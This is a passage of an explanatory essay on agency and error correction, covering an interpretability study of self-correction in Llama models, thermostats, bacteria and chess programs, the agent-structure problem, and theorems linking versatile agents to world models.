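By itself, the restart phrase is poor evidence of correction. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised its restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent, but the proportion that succeeded stayed about the same. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without making them more successful.

McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 components whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers, and disabled them by setting their activity to zero. Recoveries fell from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent of replies. Disabling random components with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2 per cent, a change within the margin of error. On 20 new questions, disabling the 26 components reduced recoveries by 30 to 45 per cent. First attempts were about as good as before, so the components seem to affect recovery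 more than writing in general.

This is the best evidence here for the first explanation, since the likely-text explanation gives no reason to expect these components to matter more than random ones. But most of the recoveries still happened, and the components may help produce the restart rather than detect the error. About half of them were more active during on-topic text, which is odd for an error detector. To settle the question, an experimenter could set the components to their off-topic pattern while the model is answering correctly, like biasing the position sensor on the motor-driven mass. If the components carry an error signal, the model should interrupt a good answer to fix it. The experimenter would also have to check that the same pattern makes the model return to whatever question it was asked, because components that only made "wait" more likely could also cause the interruption.

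## Is error correction enough for agency, and is it needed?

A thermostat passes tests that the marble fails. If somebody makes its thermometer read two degrees too high, the room settles about two degrees too cold, so the thermostat is acting on a measured error. Yet many people would hesitate to call it an agent. Someone who throws a spear at a target, by contrast, is clearly acting for a purpose, but can't correct its path once it is in the air.

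### Is the thermostat an agent?

The case for calling a thermostat a minimal agent is that it takes in information, acts on its surroundings and works towards a target that anybody can change with the dial. Anyone who denies that this is enough has to say what a more sophisticated controller adds. In 1979, the computer scientist John McCarthy even credited the thermostat with three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or about right. He accepted that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but thought the simple case would help in deciding when to ascribe them to more complicated machines.

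The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that little ties a thermostat to temperature, since with different attachments the same switch could regulate the speed of a car or the level of water in a tank. He imagined giving the device more ways to detect cold, such as an eye that could see people shivering, and more ways to act, such as buying heating oil. With enough of these additions, its internal states could hardly be about anything except the warmth of the house.

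The thermostat also fails the test Kenton and colleagues proposed, because it doesn't adapt when somebody replaces its heater with a cooler. It responds to changes in the room's temperature but not to changes in what its switch does, so it only partly meets the working definition of an agent.

### Learning, self-maintenance and anticipation

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed *The ground of optimization* on the online forum LessWrong, equates agency with optimization plus learning. An agent in this sense can steer any environment in a class towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Kosoy argues that without this condition, a discussion of dangerous optimizers would also have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different solutions.

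In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a biological definition of an agent as a self-maintaining system that helps to keep itself going by regulating its exchanges with its surroundings. Self-maintenance alone is not enough. A candle flame maintains itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but it can't do anything different when the wax runs low, whereas a bacterium changes how it swims when food becomes scarcer. The definition therefore includes something like error correction, but the standard of success has to come from the system's own needs.

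López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that returning to a preferred state is too weak a test of agency, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. They say that Barandiaran and colleagues, among others, require too little, which seems unfair because a thermostat does nothing to maintain itself and so already fails Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition. López-Díaz and Gershenson's own account of biological agency adds anticipation. An agent must have its own internal organisation, which adjusts how the agent interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures.

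The table applies the three conditions to a thermostat, the bacterium *E. coli* and a conventional chess program that searches through possible moves.

| Condition | Thermostat | *E. coli* | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns which environment it is in | Hardly | Only whether conditions are improving | Not during a game |
| Acts for its own continuation | No | Yes | No |
| Anticipates | Slightly, if its designer allowed for delays | Slightly | Yes, many moves ahead |

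Learning is hard to judge because even a thermostat works in a whole class of environments, including leaky and well-insulated rooms, without anyone specifying which one it is in. A thermostat with integral control also stores information about its surroundings. In the room from the first section, staying at 20 degrees takes 2 degrees of heating per hour when it is 0 outside and 3 when it is −10, so the accumulated error settles at a different value in each case. To exclude the thermostat, the class has to include environments that call for opposite actions, such as one where the switch runs a heater and another where it runs a cooler.

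The bacterium has a similar limit. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth notes that a whole tray of bacteria can reach a sugar cube just by swimming on while the sugar concentration rises. But if somebody made the sugar poisonous, an individual bacterium would presumably keep swimming towards it. The chess program is given the whole board, so it needs no memory to locate the pieces. But if somebody secretly changed how the knight moves, it would keep planning with the old rules.

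An individual can also anticipate events without having learned to. A thermostat can be designed to switch off early, and bacteria can evolve to prepare for a sugar before it arrives. In 2009, Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported that *E. coli*, which meets the sugar lactose before maltose on its way through the gut, starts preparing to digest maltose as soon as it detects lactose. After about 500 generations with lactose but no maltose, the bacteria had largely lost this response.

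Requiring self-maintenance excludes the chess program however well it plays, and would exclude a far more capable robot that did nothing to keep itself going. It might also seem to exclude a parent who runs into a burning house to save a child, but defenders can reply that the requirement applies to the organisation behind the action, not to every action. Whether the requirement is reasonable depends on what the concept of agency is for. A biologist who wants to know what distinguishes organisms from machines has good reason to include it, while someone worried about the effects a machine might have has much less reason to.

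### Acting without correcting

John Wentworth raised the problem of one-shot optimization in a comment on Flint's essay. Flint's program for the square root of two repeatedly corrects its guess, but a program can also minimize a function by finding a formula for its slope and solving for the point where the slope is zero. For x² − 6x + 10, the slope is 2x − 6, so the minimum is at x = 3. If somebody changes the 6 in the slope formula to an 8 before the last step, the program returns 4 and doesn't correct the error. Wentworth argues that optimization problems don't usually involve time, so a definition of optimization shouldn't require gradual improvement.

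The essay *Selection vs Control* proposes splitting the idea of an optimizer into selection and control. Roughly, selection compares several options and picks one, as a search program does, while control steers a single course of events as it unfolds, as a thermostat does. Selection can produce an action that nobody controls afterward.

A spear throw can be selected for its effect even though it can't be corrected in flight. Ignoring air resistance and the height of the hand, a spear released at 45 degrees lands v²/g metres away, where v is its speed and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. Hitting a target at 20 metres takes a speed of 14 metres per second, and at 25 metres about 15.7. A thrower who matches the speed to the distance has selected an action for its effect, and would have thrown harder if the target had been further away. But if the spear thrown at the 20-metre target leaves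 the hand 1 per cent too fast, it lands 40 centimetres too far, and nothing corrects the error. The thrower resembles Ashby's cause-controlled regulator, which responds to circumstances before an error occurs.

Well-rehearsed movements can also run without feedback for short periods. In 1951, the psychologist Karl Lashley observed that a musician's fingers can make sixteen strokes a second, which seems too fast for the feel of one stroke to guide the next. The musician can still hear a wrong note and take more care with the next phrase, so the same performance can be open-loop over a tenth of a second and include error correction over several seconds.

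One reply is that the correction took place earlier. The musician practised, and the thrower learned from spears that fell short. A planner may also simulate a throw and correct the predicted miss before acting. Earlier correction often explains why an action succeeds, but that doesn't make it part of what agency is. An exact copy of a trained robot would throw equally well without ever having practised. The reply would also make a bowl count as an agent if a potter had kept reshaping it until marbles came to rest exactly in the middle.

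Error correction is still important for reliability. Someone who walks across a plain one degree off course will be 17 metres off after a kilometre, unless they look up and adjust. So agents that carry out long tasks in unpredictable surroundings usually need to correct errors, but an agent can perform a single well-chosen act without doing so.

### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

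If agency involves selecting actions for their effects, it would be useful to know when a system's behaviour shows that something inside it is doing the selecting. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, proposes as a working hypothesis that an agent consists of a world model that improves with observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of the agent's values that picks out the best result. The *agent-structure problem* is whether a system that reliably steers many different environments towards a target must be organised in roughly this way.

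A lookup table is the obvious counterexample. It lists every possible sequence of observations and the action to take after each. For any successful agent, some table would produce the same behaviour over a limited time, although it contains no planner. The table would usually be impossibly large. With ten possible observations at each step, 20 steps would need more than 10²⁰ rows.

Altair suggests two ways to exclude such tables. One is to limit the length of a policy's description, so that any policy that still performs well has to compress the table. The limit must leave room for a real agent, since a ten-line program can't do much. The other is to add new environments, because the table has no rows for observations that its maker did not foresee.

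Short rules are more relevant to error correction than giant tables. A thermostat follows a table with two rows, one for "too cold" and one for "too warm", which is short enough to meet almost any limit on length. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, where following the left-hand wall always leads to the exit without a map or plan. A system can therefore correct errors, or solve every maze of a certain kind, without having the structure of an agent. Only a more varied set of environments could exclude these shortcuts.

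A comment on Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) gives the example of a pathogen, which can steer a large population towards coughing without planning anything. The commenter notes the possible reply that a planner must have built the pathogen, but this doesn't work for natural diseases unless evolution counts as a planner.

Altair hopes to score policies from 0, for a lookup table, to 1, for an ideal agent, and to calculate a minimum score from a policy's length, running time and performance. Most of these terms still lack exact definitions, so the idea is not yet a mathematical conjecture. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* adds that a negative answer would also be useful, because it would mean that a system could perform reliably in many environments without being an agent, which might make it safer.

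### What a versatile agent must encode

Several recent theorems connect versatility with models of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives a goal as input and can achieve many goals, including some with long sequences of subgoals. They prove that anyone who sees how it responds to enough goals can estimate the probability of every result of every action.

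Suppose a sticky door opens with probability 0.7 each time a robot pushes it. An experimenter tells the robot to press either a blue or a red button and then push the closed door ten times. The robot succeeds if it pressed blue and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than k times. The chance of at most 6 openings is 0.35 and the chance of at most 7 is 0.62, so an optimal robot presses red when k is 6 or less and blue when k is 7 or more. From the value of k at which the robot switches, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten.

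Real agents are not optimal, so the theorem allows for failures. Suppose that an agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to n subgoals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the estimate of a probability P is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true value. The error bound shrinks as n grows, so agents capable of longer tasks must encode more accurate models. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

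The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees the environment's full state, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The agent must not choose at random and must be able to pursue goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate results without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities.

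Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, vary the environment instead of the goal. In their theorem, an agent makes a single decision after being told how the environment has changed. If it decides well after every change in a broad class, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, which describes how the variables affect one another. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment. To judge the patients' risks without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms are connected. The theorem excludes some finely balanced cases. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and the decision does not affect the environment.

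This last assumption means that the agent cannot bring anything in its environment back to a target. A system can therefore meet the theorem's conditions, and encode a causal model, without correcting any errors in its environment. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, but their proof shows that making robust decisions and correcting errors are different abilities.

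Later work relaxes the 2025 theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that an agent performs well on average, but points out that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

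*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that must find out which environment they are in. If a cold room's switch runs a heater in one environment and a cooler in another, an agent that does well in both must have different memories in each when it decides whether to turn the switch on. For example, suppose every good policy reaches this decision, a wrong choice loses 10 points, and the agent scores at most 1 point below the best possible in either environment. The agent can then choose wrongly at most a tenth of the time, so somebody who could read its memory could identify the environment at least 90 per cent of the time. This gives Kosoy's learning condition a precise form. An ordinary thermostat fails it, but the earlier thermostat that tested its own heater could pass if it remembered the result.

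The marble in its bowl could not satisfy these theorems, because it receives no goals and always responds to the same position and velocity in the same way. A spring with a movable anchor can be given a new target, but it can't respond to an either-or goal like the robot's. Some devices that are passive in the engineer's sense, meaning they never give out more energy than they have taken in, could do more. In some toy computers, marbles roll downhill and flip small levers to carry out arithmetic. A large enough version could follow any policy with a finite description for a limited time, powered only by the height of the marbles at the start. Its success would not be passive stability, however, because its levers would carry signals about the goal and the surroundings.

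A giant lookup table could also satisfy the theorems. Richens and colleagues show that one can reconstruct a model from the agent's policy, but they say this doesn't prove the agent uses a model to plan. A table that gave a good action for every goal and history would encode the same probabilities as a planner. The theorems show what information a versatile agent must contain, but not whether it has a separate model and planner, so they don't solve Altair's problem.

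### Is agency a degree, a kind or a description?

Flint places the ball in the valley and the robot on a continuous scale of robustness. Altair's proposed score also comes in degrees, but it measures internal structure. On either view, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on where one draws the line, as does whether 15 degrees is warm. The problem is choosing the scale, since the chess program ranks above the bacterium for foresight but below it for self-maintenance.

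Barandiaran and colleagues treat agency as a kind of organisation. A bacterium has this organisation, and making a thermostat more accurate doesn't bring it any closer to having it. This explains why agency seems to be more than good performance, but it leaves borderline cases, such as viruses, which depend on a cell's machinery to reproduce. López-Díaz and Gershenson also emphasise organisation, but they reject all-or-nothing verdicts and look for several separate properties that experiments could detect.

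In Dennett's view, agency is partly a matter of description. A system counts as having beliefs and goals if treating it that way is a good method of predicting what it will do. It is far easier to predict a chess program's next move by asking which move would be best than by tracing its electronics. Attributing goals to a thermostat adds little to what its wiring diagram already predicts, and attributing them to the marble adds nothing to the physics. Others hold that whether a system is an agent also depends on where an observer draws its boundary and which of its outputs count as actions, much as the beliefs in Virgo and colleagues' theorem depend on the observer.

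These choices don't make the answer arbitrary. Once an observer has chosen the box on the wall as the system and the room's temperature as the outcome, a test can show whether biasing the thermometer changes that temperature. Supporters of all three views can accept the result and still disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent.
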